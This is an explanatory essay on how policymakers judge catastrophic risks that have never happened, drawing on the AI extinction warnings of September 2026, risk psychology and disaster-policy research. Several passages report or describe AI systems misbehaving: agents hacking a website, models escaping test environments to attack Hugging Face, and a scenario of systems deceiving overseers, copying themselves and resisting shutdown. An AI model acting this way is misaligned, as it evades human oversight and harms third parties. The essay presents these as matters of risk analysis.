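# How policymakers judge catastrophic risks that have never happened

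## What it means to perceive a threat that has never occurred

Governments prepare for most disasters by studying earlier ones. Engineers set the height of a flood wall from records of past floods, and health ministries stock vaccines because influenza comes back every winter. A few hazards have no such record. Nobody has lived through human extinction or a pandemic several times deadlier than any in history, but officials still have to decide whether to spend money, pass laws or restrict a technology because of them. Psychologists, political scientists and risk researchers have studied how people make such decisions. The US Congress publicly faced one in September 2026.

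On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just quit the AI company Anthropic after four months as a researcher, posted on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026). A member of Congress who read these claims had no past event to compare them with.

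Politicians still reached firm but very different conclusions. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. President Trump first attributed the predictions to "negative forces" (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). A day later he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026). On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders held a closed briefing for senators. The invited speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (Stan, *Bernie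 Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Leaving the briefing, Hinton warned that perhaps a year remained to set limits (Fourlis, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026).

If Coxon is right and Congress does nothing, there will be no chance to correct the mistake. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have promised a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If Congress passes it and Coxon is wrong, the country would give up whatever benefits the technology might have brought and get nothing in return. Coxon's warning would then be a false alarm, meaning a warning that leads people to make sacrifices to prevent a danger that was absent or much smaller than claimed.

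### Who perceives what

Perceiving a threat means judging that something could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is, and how soon it might come. People can agree on one of these judgements and disagree on another. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then urged the government to put serious money into AI safety research, which shows that someone can think a disaster unlikely and still want to know more about it.

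A hazard is whatever could do the harm, such as a virus, a volcano or an AI system. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm ranging from millions of deaths or the breakdown of a society up to human extinction. Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues assessed six such hazards for the RAND Corporation (supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI), but judged nuclear war unlikely to pose a risk of extinction. Public argument about AI tends to blur the difference between extinction and lesser catastrophes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction beside an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates are of different events, so anyone who takes both as "the odds of doom" has misunderstood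 at least one.

Policymakers include elected politicians, the civil servants who draft and carry out policy, and the advisers who brief them. Advisers matter more than their rank suggests because few politicians have time to study a new hazard. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. A member of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none.

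The public forms its own perceptions of threats, and politicians pay attention to them. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within about a day. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were more willing to engage once they saw that constituents cared, so she brought press cuttings and a poll in which 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. But public anger about AI is an unreliable sign of concern about extinction, because it may be about something else. Axios pointed out that Americans had begun to sour on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres well before extinction came up.

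### Three senses of "no precedent"

An unprecedented risk is one whose harm, cause or scale has no example in the historical record. People use the phrase "no precedent" for all three, but they are worth distinguishing because they leave officials with different amounts of evidence.

Human extinction has never occurred. This is less reassuring than it seems, because no one would be left to record it if it had. Extinction is common among other species, however. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reminded a Senate forum that humans have driven a mass extinction of other species over the last 10,000 years.

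When AI systems act on their own, the new element is the cause of the incident. Irwin reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) that in May 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction) hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. Website hijacking is nearly as old as the web, so an official who sorts incidents by damage would file this one under petty computer crime. Sorting by cause would set it apart, because no person had decided to attack the site.

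A pandemic worse than the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people, would be new only in scale. Doctors know what kinds of pathogens cause such outbreaks and how they spread, and governments already have agencies that watch for the next one. An official who wants to imagine a pandemic three times as bad can make a crude start by multiplying the effects of the 1918 one.

The categories can also combine. Moon and colleagues discuss synthetic pandemics, in which someone builds the pathogen, and this new cause might produce a pandemic on a new scale. Extinction through AI would be a new kind of harm with a new cause. Past disasters are of little use for estimating its risk, and early incidents like the German one provide evidence about the cause but don't show whether anything so small could grow into extinction. Much of the case for and against worrying therefore has to rest on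 anticipatory assessment, which is an estimate based on theory, models, tests or expert judgement, without a record of past cases.

### Misuse and loss of control

The warnings of September 2026 conflated two dangers that call for different evidence, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Axios describes a version in which a system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. In its worst case, AI improves AI faster than anyone can follow. Loss of control can result from what engineers call a specification failure, in which a system pursues the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they meant.

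Some governments have accepted the distinction between misuse and loss of control. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that risks might come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves". García Martínez quotes the speech to the lawmakers she meets. The two categories can overlap, as when a criminal releases an AI agent and then cannot recall it.

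As of December 2026, AI systems can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision, find and exploit weaknesses in software, and do part of the research used to build their successors. All three abilities had improved greatly within a year. By April, Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to selected customers because the model could apparently break into banks and government agencies. OpenAI's developers reported that models had escaped from supposedly secure test environments, reached the internet and jointly attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than its earlier models and, according to Irwin, harder to monitor. These events are strong evidence that AI systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes, but it is still unclear how much worse such behaviour could get.

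### Threats without a rival

Most academic work on threat perception comes from the study of international relations, where a threat normally comes from a particular actor. According to *The perception of migration and migrants as a threat*, scholars in that field usually study how two states read and misread each other, and by a threat they generally mean potential harm to a state's territory or political regime. The central figure is Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University. *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* credits him with shaping a wider range of crucial subjects than any other scholar in the field.

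Jervis's article *Deterrence and Perception*, from the winter of 1982–83, starts with a simple calculation. One state deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment for an act would outweigh the gain. If *c* is the cost the threatening state could inflict, *p* the probability that it would follow through, and *V* the value of the act to the target, then the target holds back when *p* × *c* is greater than *V*. All three quantities are the target's perceptions, and the state that issues the threat can misjudge any of them.

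Theodore Roosevelt misjudged how his threat would be perceived when he warned the two sides in a Cuban conflict that he would send troops if anyone raided American property. Each side thought an American intervention would help it, so both began harassing Americans to provoke one. Japan's leaders made a subtler error in 1941. They had no doubt that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war followed by a settlement, and so they greatly underestimated the cost of war.

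Estimates of *p* are usually based on capability and intent. A state's threat is more credible when the state is strong enough to carry it out and when it has a reputation for resolve. Analysts can count missiles, but resolve is harder to observe, and Jervis concedes that scholars know "remarkably little" about how people form and revise their judgements of credibility.

Misuse of AI fits this scheme fairly well, since a terrorist group has aims that an intelligence service can investigate. Loss of control fits badly because, although its cost is easy to state, analysts lack the evidence they would normally use to estimate its probability. There is no government whose resolve they could gauge and no history of threats carried out or abandoned. It is also unclear whom one would deter.

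Looking for intent may mislead policymakers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) told a Senate committee that "competence is the problem", and compared humanity to a chess player facing a better program. The player loses whether or not the program is hostile. Bourgon drew the same lesson from the species that humans have wiped out, mostly without hostility. Yet García Martínez says that one of the misconceptions that derail her briefings is that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. Someone who assumes this and sees no malice will conclude that there is no danger.

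One could drop intent from the scheme and judge threats from capability alone. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009) describes American planners doing roughly this in the Cold War. They inferred an adversary's intentions from its capabilities, combined with worst-case scenarios. This method would let policymakers judge AI, but they would reach the same verdict on every sufficiently powerful system, safe or not, so they should expect false alarms.

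Officials often interpret an unprecedented threat as a threat from a foreign rival. On the day he called extinction a hoax, Trump also said that the United States must not lose the AI race with China. One day earlier, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and had singled out the hacking abilities of two American models. Both worries are reasonable, but they treat AI as a threat from a foreign power, which is the kind of threat both men's institutions exist to assess.

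### "Concrete" and "speculative"

When people call a catastrophic risk that has never happened "concrete" or "speculative", the words are better understood as their judgments about the hazard than as descriptions of it. Trump and Hinton reached opposite judgments about the same AI hazard in the same week, although AI had not changed in between.

People usually call a threat "concrete" because it has some combination of four things: an identified cause, an understood mechanism, known victims and an agreed measurement. Pandemic influenza has all four. Laboratories can isolate the virus, doctors can explain how it spreads between people, past outbreaks show who dies, and health agencies count cases and deaths by broadly shared rules. AI-assisted bioterrorism shares most of these with ordinary disease, which may be part of why misuse is the easier danger to explain to an official.

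Loss of control has much weaker supports. Researchers can describe a possible cause step by step and have seen some of the steps, but nobody has observed the whole sequence. Everyone would be a victim, which can leave the risk without a political constituency, because there are no bereaved families to testify and no damaged district with a representative to speak for it. Measurement is the weakest support. Hubinger presented his 10% as what he "personally" thinks, and no instrument exists that could correct his estimate.

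A hazard can be well understood even if it has never happened. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. No such fire had occurred, but physicists could calculate from known reactions whether one could sustain itself, and there turned out to be no danger. There is no comparable theory for AI. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) recall Compton's problem when presenting a survey of national security practitioners, who disagreed about whether a loss of control of AI would be visible before it mattered.

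The four supports reflect how well people understand a hazard, which is only loosely related to how large it is. A hazard with an obvious cause and named victims can still be minor, and a large one can lack all four supports until late. It is therefore a mistake to treat "speculative" as meaning "improbable", or to treat a vivid mechanism as proof.

When a threat has never occurred, people seem to judge it by their own experience with the technology involved. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez, a campaigner, that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez says, half-jokingly, that one robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. Her impression comes from meetings where she was trying to persuade people, and it cannot show how common such reactions are. Still, the recipes and the backflip both apparently affected whether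 people thought the danger was real, though neither is much evidence about extinction.

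## How people judge events they have never experienced

The parliamentary staffer who thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes was judging a technology by the examples that came to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called this habit the availability heuristic. People who use it judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine instances of it. This works well most of the time, because common things are usually easier to recall. It misleads people when examples come to mind easily for some other reason, or when there are no examples at all.

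In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and K is third about twice as often as it is first. But 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the typical guess was that first place was twice as common. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people finding it easier to think of words that begin with K, such as "kitchen", than words with K in third place, such as "bake".

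That explanation is in some doubt. In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) discussed the objection that the five letters were unrepresentative, since 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place. Someone who knew only this would sensibly guess "first" for all five letters and be wrong each time. When they tested German speakers on a wider set of letters, the guesses roughly followed the true frequencies. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records that the original error was replicated in 2016 with about 2,900 people, but this doesn't settle why people make it.

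At the end of their paper, Tversky and Kahneman discussed events so unusual that the past seems to be no guide. Unlike letters, such events have no true frequency that anyone can look up. Tversky and Kahneman conjectured, without experimental evidence, that people judge these events by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, people decide that the event is impossible or very unlikely. If they think of many stories, or one especially compelling story, they decide that it is probable. People can therefore neglect an unprecedented hazard for lack of a good story, or overestimate its probability because of a compelling one.

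Experts, too, can judge a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes an experiment with professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion presumably gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the scenario easier to believe.

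Experience of small disasters can also limit what people imagine. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Tversky and Kahneman quote, studied people who managed property on flood plains and found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. Yudkowsky suggests that people may likewise underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened, which is plausible, although the evidence is about floods.

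### Misjudging what kills people

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues tested how well people judge real dangers. They paired 41 causes of death and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group whose members were among the best-informed people in town, which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members knew it. The students rated tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people. In a further experiment, participants estimated the yearly deaths from each cause and tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones.

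One item on the list concerned smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, while the smallpox vaccine killed a few people a year. About three-quarters of the students still thought that the disease killed more people than the vaccine did, perhaps because everyone had heard of smallpox and it has a terrible history. People evidently do not always think a hazard is harmless when there have been no recent cases.

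Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people overestimated dramatic causes of death partly because newspapers reported homicides and tornadoes much more than diabetes. Textbooks have repeated this explanation for decades, but the evidence now seems to support only part of it. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only in the original American data did people overestimate them relative to less dramatic ones. In all three datasets, the number of cases people knew of among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates better than media coverage did.

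If Pachur is right, heavy news coverage of a possible catastrophe may change people's sense of how likely it is less than one would expect. Nobody knows a victim of an event that has never happened, such as an AI takeover. Coverage could still make people more worried or put the subject on politicians' agendas. Pachur says his results do not rule this out, since he looked only at estimates of frequency.

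### The tragedy of the uncommons

*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that societies cannot learn to manage rare catastrophes from experience, as they do with some other shared dangers. A fishing community that takes too many fish, for example, sees its catch shrink and can then agree on limits. Wiener, a law professor who worked on environmental policy in the White House, attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to both psychology and politics, and singles out unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

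Unavailability is the effect of the availability heuristic on hazards that no one alive has seen do harm. People can't recall a case, and they take this as a sign that the hazard is improbable. They therefore don't ask for protection, officials don't offer it, and the hazard gets little public discussion, which keeps it hard to bring to mind.

Mass numbing means that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. A single death can upset people deeply, but a thousand deaths do not upset them a thousand times more. This can greatly reduce concern about unlikely catastrophes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used the example of 200 certain deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases. If, for illustration, concern grew with the square root of the death toll, the certain deaths would produce about 14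 units of concern (√200). The catastrophe would produce about 14,000 units if it were certain, but only 0.014 at odds of one in a million. People would then care a thousand times less about the catastrophe than about the certain deaths.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies in which people chose between risks with the same expected number of deaths. In 13 of the 19 results, people tended to prefer the option in which many could die together. They tended to avoid it in only three.

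Another possible reason, besides numbing, is that the option that could kill everyone usually also offers a chance that nobody dies. People's preference can also depend on wording. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% gambled. When the same choice was described as saving 200 people for certain or taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% took the certain option. Since a change of wording can reverse the result, it is hard to say that people are either numb to mass death or averse to it.

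Underdeterrence means that the people who create a risk have too little reason to avoid it. Courts discourage dangerous behaviour by making those responsible pay afterwards, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $10 billion might make a product with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected penalty is at most $100 million, because bankruptcy caps what it can lose. In a bad enough catastrophe, there would be no court to hear the case and perhaps no one to bring it. Politicians are also underdeterred, since the voters who might have punished them for negligence would be dead. Unlike the two psychological effects, underdeterrence would remain even if everyone judged the probability correctly.

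Wiener argues that the best reason to act early on a rare catastrophe is that nobody will get to learn from it. Advocates of early action often appeal to uncertainty instead, but many ordinary risks are also uncertain, and societies can try something, see what happens and adjust. Wiener's argument doesn't justify every precaution, and he warns that a badly chosen one could distract from worse dangers or even create a catastrophic risk of its own.

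### Being told and finding out

People can learn about a risk by reading the odds or by experiencing it, and they seem to treat rare events differently in the two cases. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed this in 2004, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read descriptions of simple gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one for real money.

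In one gamble, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The second option is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to find out the odds for themselves.

Most of the difference seems to come from how little the students sampled. They typically pressed each button about seven times. The chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so many students would not have known the large loss existed. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than its true odds implied chose the risky button, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. The students also gave more weight to recent results. Across all the gambles, the second half of what they saw predicted 75% of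 their choices, and the first half only 59%.

Critics have argued that the students reasoned sensibly from unlucky samples, so we can learn little about psychology from the result. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, maintain that the effect goes beyond sampling error. Sampling error alone is enough to mislead people about catastrophes without precedent, so for these it hardly matters who is right. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 60% chance of not happening in 50 years. An official could spend a whole career without seeing it and conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that it was not worth worrying about. Similarly, people who use a chatbot every day have seen hundreds of harmless answers, but they can learn very little from these about rare failures and almost nothing about more powerful systems.

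Elke Weber, a psychologist and one of Hertwig's co-authors, applied the gap to climate change. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argues that worry is what gets people to take precautions, and that personal experience produces worry much more effectively than statistics do. In 2006 most Americans had not noticed any serious harm from global warming. They knew it only through descriptions full of averages and distant dates, which rarely frighten people. In Weber's view, climate scientists were more alarmed partly because some of them had watched the Arctic change and partly because they were trained to take model results seriously.

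In the laboratory, however, people who read the odds of a rare event tend to give it too much weight. In Weber's example, parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, and some refuse it. Their doctor has the same figure but also remembers thousands of children who were fine. If a description can frighten these parents, it is not obvious why descriptions of climate change should leave people calm. Weber's answer is that abstract and delayed harms do not provoke the same gut reaction. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that the gap between description and experience cannot by itself explain why people feel little alarm.

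### How a technology can be both neglected and feared

Paul Slovic, a co-author of the study of causes of death, spent years investigating which kinds of hazard provoke that reaction. In *Perception of Risk* (1987) he described surveys in which people rated many hazards on a long list of characteristics. Two clusters of characteristics stood out. One, which Slovic called dread, covers hazards that people feel they cannot control and that could kill many at once. The other covers hazards that are new, unfamiliar to science, invisible or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. League of Women Voters members and students ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Dread was the more important cluster. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

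An AI system that escapes human control would seem to score near the maximum on both dread and novelty. Slovic's work suggests that people would be terrified of it, while Wiener's suggests that they would ignore it. Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas Slovic found the reverse for nuclear power.

The two views can be reconciled. Slovic's respondents were given a list of hazards that included nuclear power, whereas Wiener describes hazards that people seldom think about. A person can go years without thinking about a technology and then find it frightening when someone raises the subject. On this reading, whether people neglect or fear a hazard depends mainly on whether something has brought it to mind. Sunstein and Zeckhauser similarly argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people who readily recall a relevant event may take excessive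 precautions, while those who recall none will tend to do too little.

Hearing other people talk about a hazard can bring it to mind, though an actual disaster is the more obvious trigger. Kuran and Sunstein describe how this talk can spread in what they call an availability cascade. Some people come to believe in a danger because others appear to believe in it, while others have private doubts but keep quiet or play along to protect their social standing. Each new voice makes the danger seem more plausible to the next person, and activists who understand this can try to start a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns sometimes do good and sometimes do harm. The rapid spread of Jacob Coxon's warning about AI in September 2026 fits their description, but a true warning could spread in the same way, so the pattern doesn't help us decide whether Coxon was right.

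Sunstein's *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007) compares a risk Americans feared with one they neglected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States took aggressive action against terrorism but did very little about climate change. By the time he wrote, the Iraq war had cost the country more than it was expected to spend complying with the Kyoto Protocol, an international treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Americans had watched a terrorist attack happen and could easily picture another. The prospect was so awful that they paid little attention to how likely it was, and they had an enemy to be angry at. Climate change involved no comparable event or enemy, and most of its harm lay in the future.

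Sunstein thought that Americans were doing a rough cost-benefit analysis, in which fighting terrorism would make them safer soon at an acceptable cost and cutting emissions would not. But he argued that vivid memories, outrage and short-sightedness had distorted their estimates of the costs and benefits. He expected Americans to support strong climate policy only if it became cheap, or if new information, perhaps from a dramatic incident, convinced them that they would soon gain a lot from it.

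Terrorism and climate change differ in so many ways that it is hard to know how much each factor mattered. Still, the comparison suggests another reason AI misuse is easier to explain to officials than loss of control. Misuse has a human culprit and resembles attacks that people remember.

### Are politicians any different?

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or an ordinary citizen. Politicians have advisers and a lot of practice making decisions, so they might do better.

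Lior Sheffer and colleagues tested this in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018) by giving sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel a set of decision problems and comparing their answers with those of citizens. The politicians did no better than the citizens, and on some problems they did worse. They were more inclined to stick with a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and to prefer a policy when the researchers presented it as the existing one. Their willingness to take risks depended heavily on whether the problem described outcomes as gains or losses, as in the disease problem above.

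The preference for existing policy could lead governments to continue neglecting a new hazard that no rules cover. It could also lead them to keep a costly precaution even after the danger turns out to be small.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the general public. He found that political scientists tend to exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. He also examined 43 years of surveys on foreign policy opinion. Elites and the public disagreed in these surveys, but much of the disagreement reflected elites' characteristics, such as education, rather than any special expertise.

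Together these two studies make it reasonable to use experiments on ordinary people as a first guide to how politicians think. But these experiments measure how much people change their answers when the researcher changes the question. Politicians and citizens could react identically to a change of wording and still have very different beliefs about a hazard, because only the politicians have had a classified briefing.

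Few experiments on either group deal with unprecedented catastrophes. The large loss in Hertwig's gamble cost a student 64 cents. Most of the studies in Rheinberger and Treich's review involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and many disasters of that size have happened. Sunstein's hypothetical question about 200 million deaths is a rare exception. Applying these findings to an official thinking about human extinction therefore requires a lot of extrapolation.

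## How witnessed harm changes what officials believe

Small gambles in a laboratory are a poor guide to how officials react to a real disaster, but disasters happen often enough for researchers to study those reactions directly. Witnessed harm, meaning damage that people have seen in person or in the news, can change what they believe. The change often fades within a few years, and whether it leads to new policy depends a lot on what people had prepared beforehand.

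### From an event to a decision

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials in Washington to find out why the government took up some problems and ignored others. He concluded that three "streams" develop more or less independently: people come to see a condition as a problem (the problem stream), specialists work out proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind (the policy stream), and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion (the politics stream). When all three come together, they open a "policy window", a short period in which a major change is possible.

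Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters that open such windows. He called them focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Learning at the same time matters because officials who hear first can decide how to present the news. Birkland also found that similar disasters could have very different effects on Congress. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists proposed ways to make buildings safer. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

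Kingdon and Birkland together suggest a sequence in which people notice an event and argue about what it means. Someone then proposes a solution, and officials either adopt it or lose interest. For a familiar hazard, the argument about meaning is usually short, because people can easily agree that a town that has flooded is prone to floods. They find it much harder to agree on what a minor incident shows about a catastrophe that has never happened.

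### How long the lesson lasts

Flood insurance sales are an unusually clean measure of how quickly people lose interest. Standard American home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy at a price set by the federal government. That price barely changes after a flood, so a jump in sales probably reflects a change in beliefs. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared sales across the United States with 18 years of presidential disaster declarations, which covered 643 large floods. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with insurance rose by as much as 9% and then steadily declined. After nine years, Gallagher could detect no effect.

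One more flood should not change anyone's mind this much. Suppose a town has flooded in five of the past 50 years, which suggests a yearly risk of 10%. After another flood the record is six in 51, or about 12%. Gallagher simulated homeowners who learned from the full record since 1958, and they did not behave like real homeowners. Real homeowners' behavior makes more sense if they give recent floods extra weight or know nothing about the older ones.

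Some of the decline may be due to people moving rather than forgetting. Sales returned to normal faster in towns with growing populations, where more of the residents had presumably arrived since the flood. Governments probably have the same problem, because ministers change jobs and civil servants retire.

People also bought insurance after floods they had only seen on television. In communities that had not flooded but shared a TV market with one that had, sales rose about a third as much as in the flooded community, and the effect lasted six years. This effect is larger than Pachur's results on media coverage might suggest, although buying insurance is not the same as estimating a frequency. Viewers reacted just as strongly when the flooded town's history was unlike their own, so some may have bought protection they didn't need.

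Governments can make the lessons of a disaster last longer by creating institutions to act on them. SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed about 800 people in 2003, many of them in East Asia. Taiwan, one of the places hit, set up a permanent epidemic command centre the following year. On 31 December 2019, the day news of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan spread abroad, Taiwanese officials began inspecting passengers on flights from the city.

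The finance researchers Hong Ru, Endong Yang and Kunru Zou tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They found that people in countries with past SARS cases searched Google more for the new virus in the early weeks of COVID-19, and that governments in those countries responded sooner. Memory may not have been the cause, since many of these countries are close to China and had other reasons to worry early. South Korea responded quickly despite having had hardly any SARS cases, but it had been through an outbreak of a related disease, MERS, in 2015. Canada is a clear counterexample. SARS killed 44 people there, and Ontario then stockpiled tens of millions of protective masks, but it let most of them expire before COVID-19 arrived.

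Some legislators also seem to react to disasters. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, 2019) found that members of Congress became more likely to support bills for stronger environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their districts. The change persisted, even though it was associated with a loss of votes at the next election. It came mainly from members with safe seats, long experience or strong environmental records.

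Gagliarducci and colleagues conclude that a disaster can permanently change what politicians believe, but that only those with secure seats or firm convictions will act on the change. But bills alone are not enough to tell whether this happened or whether the hurricanes changed few minds and mostly gave committed environmentalists an occasion to do what they already wanted.

In either case, most politicians may not change their minds at all. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck within weeks of each other in 2024, most Republicans in Congress were no keener on climate policy, as Dumain reported in *Hurricanes do little to move Republicans on climate* (2024). The sociologist Lawrence Hamilton, quoted in The Daily Climate's *Hurricanes and other disasters rarely sway voter opinions on climate change*, had looked for years for an effect of single disasters on public opinion and "saw little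 evidence" of one. A single hurricane is weak evidence about climate change, since there were hurricanes long before it, so someone who doubts that the climate is changing can reasonably keep doubting after watching one destroy a town.

### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power has had three famous accidents, and governments responded very differently to each. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission, and the US regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up an institute to inspect plants and press badly run ones to improve. Orders for reactors had already been falling, and utilities now cancelled many they had planned. The regulator approved no new reactors until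 2012. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but they did not negotiate a treaty.

After the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, Soviet leaders kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. The fallout contaminated land across much of Europe, and the Soviet authorities initially evacuated about 116,000 people. Within five months of the explosion, governments had negotiated two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One obliges countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other sets out how countries help each other after an accident.

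In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident has the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl. This time the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

COVID-19 is a useful fourth case because it did vastly more harm across borders than any of the nuclear accidents.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
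|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed cause | Yes | Yes, after initial secrecy | Yes | No, the origin is still disputed |
| Serious harm abroad | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Existing international body | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA | World Health Organization |
| International result | Voluntary safety reviews | Two treaties within five months | Non-binding plan | Treaty text after more than three years |

People who hope a disaster will lead to international agreements often list conditions that make this likely: a clear cause, harm across borders, an institution that can host the talks, and a solution ready to adopt. The nuclear cases only partly support this list. All three accidents had a reasonably clear cause, and the IAEA existed throughout, so neither condition explains why only Chernobyl led to quick treaties. The IAEA probably did speed up those treaties, because the Soviet Union was already a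 member and Cold War rivals would have needed much longer to agree on a new place to talk.

Harm across borders explains the nuclear cases better, since only Chernobyl did much harm in other countries. But COVID-19 reached every country, and the resulting pandemic agreement took years, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Widespread harm evidently isn't enough to produce a strong agreement when governments disagree about who was at fault and who should pay.

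A ready solution seems to have mattered a great deal in the response to Chernobyl. Three Mile Island had not produced a treaty, but the IAEA wrote voluntary guidelines after it on reporting accidents and helping other countries. Few people paid attention to these guidelines until Chernobyl, when diplomats had a text they could turn into treaties.

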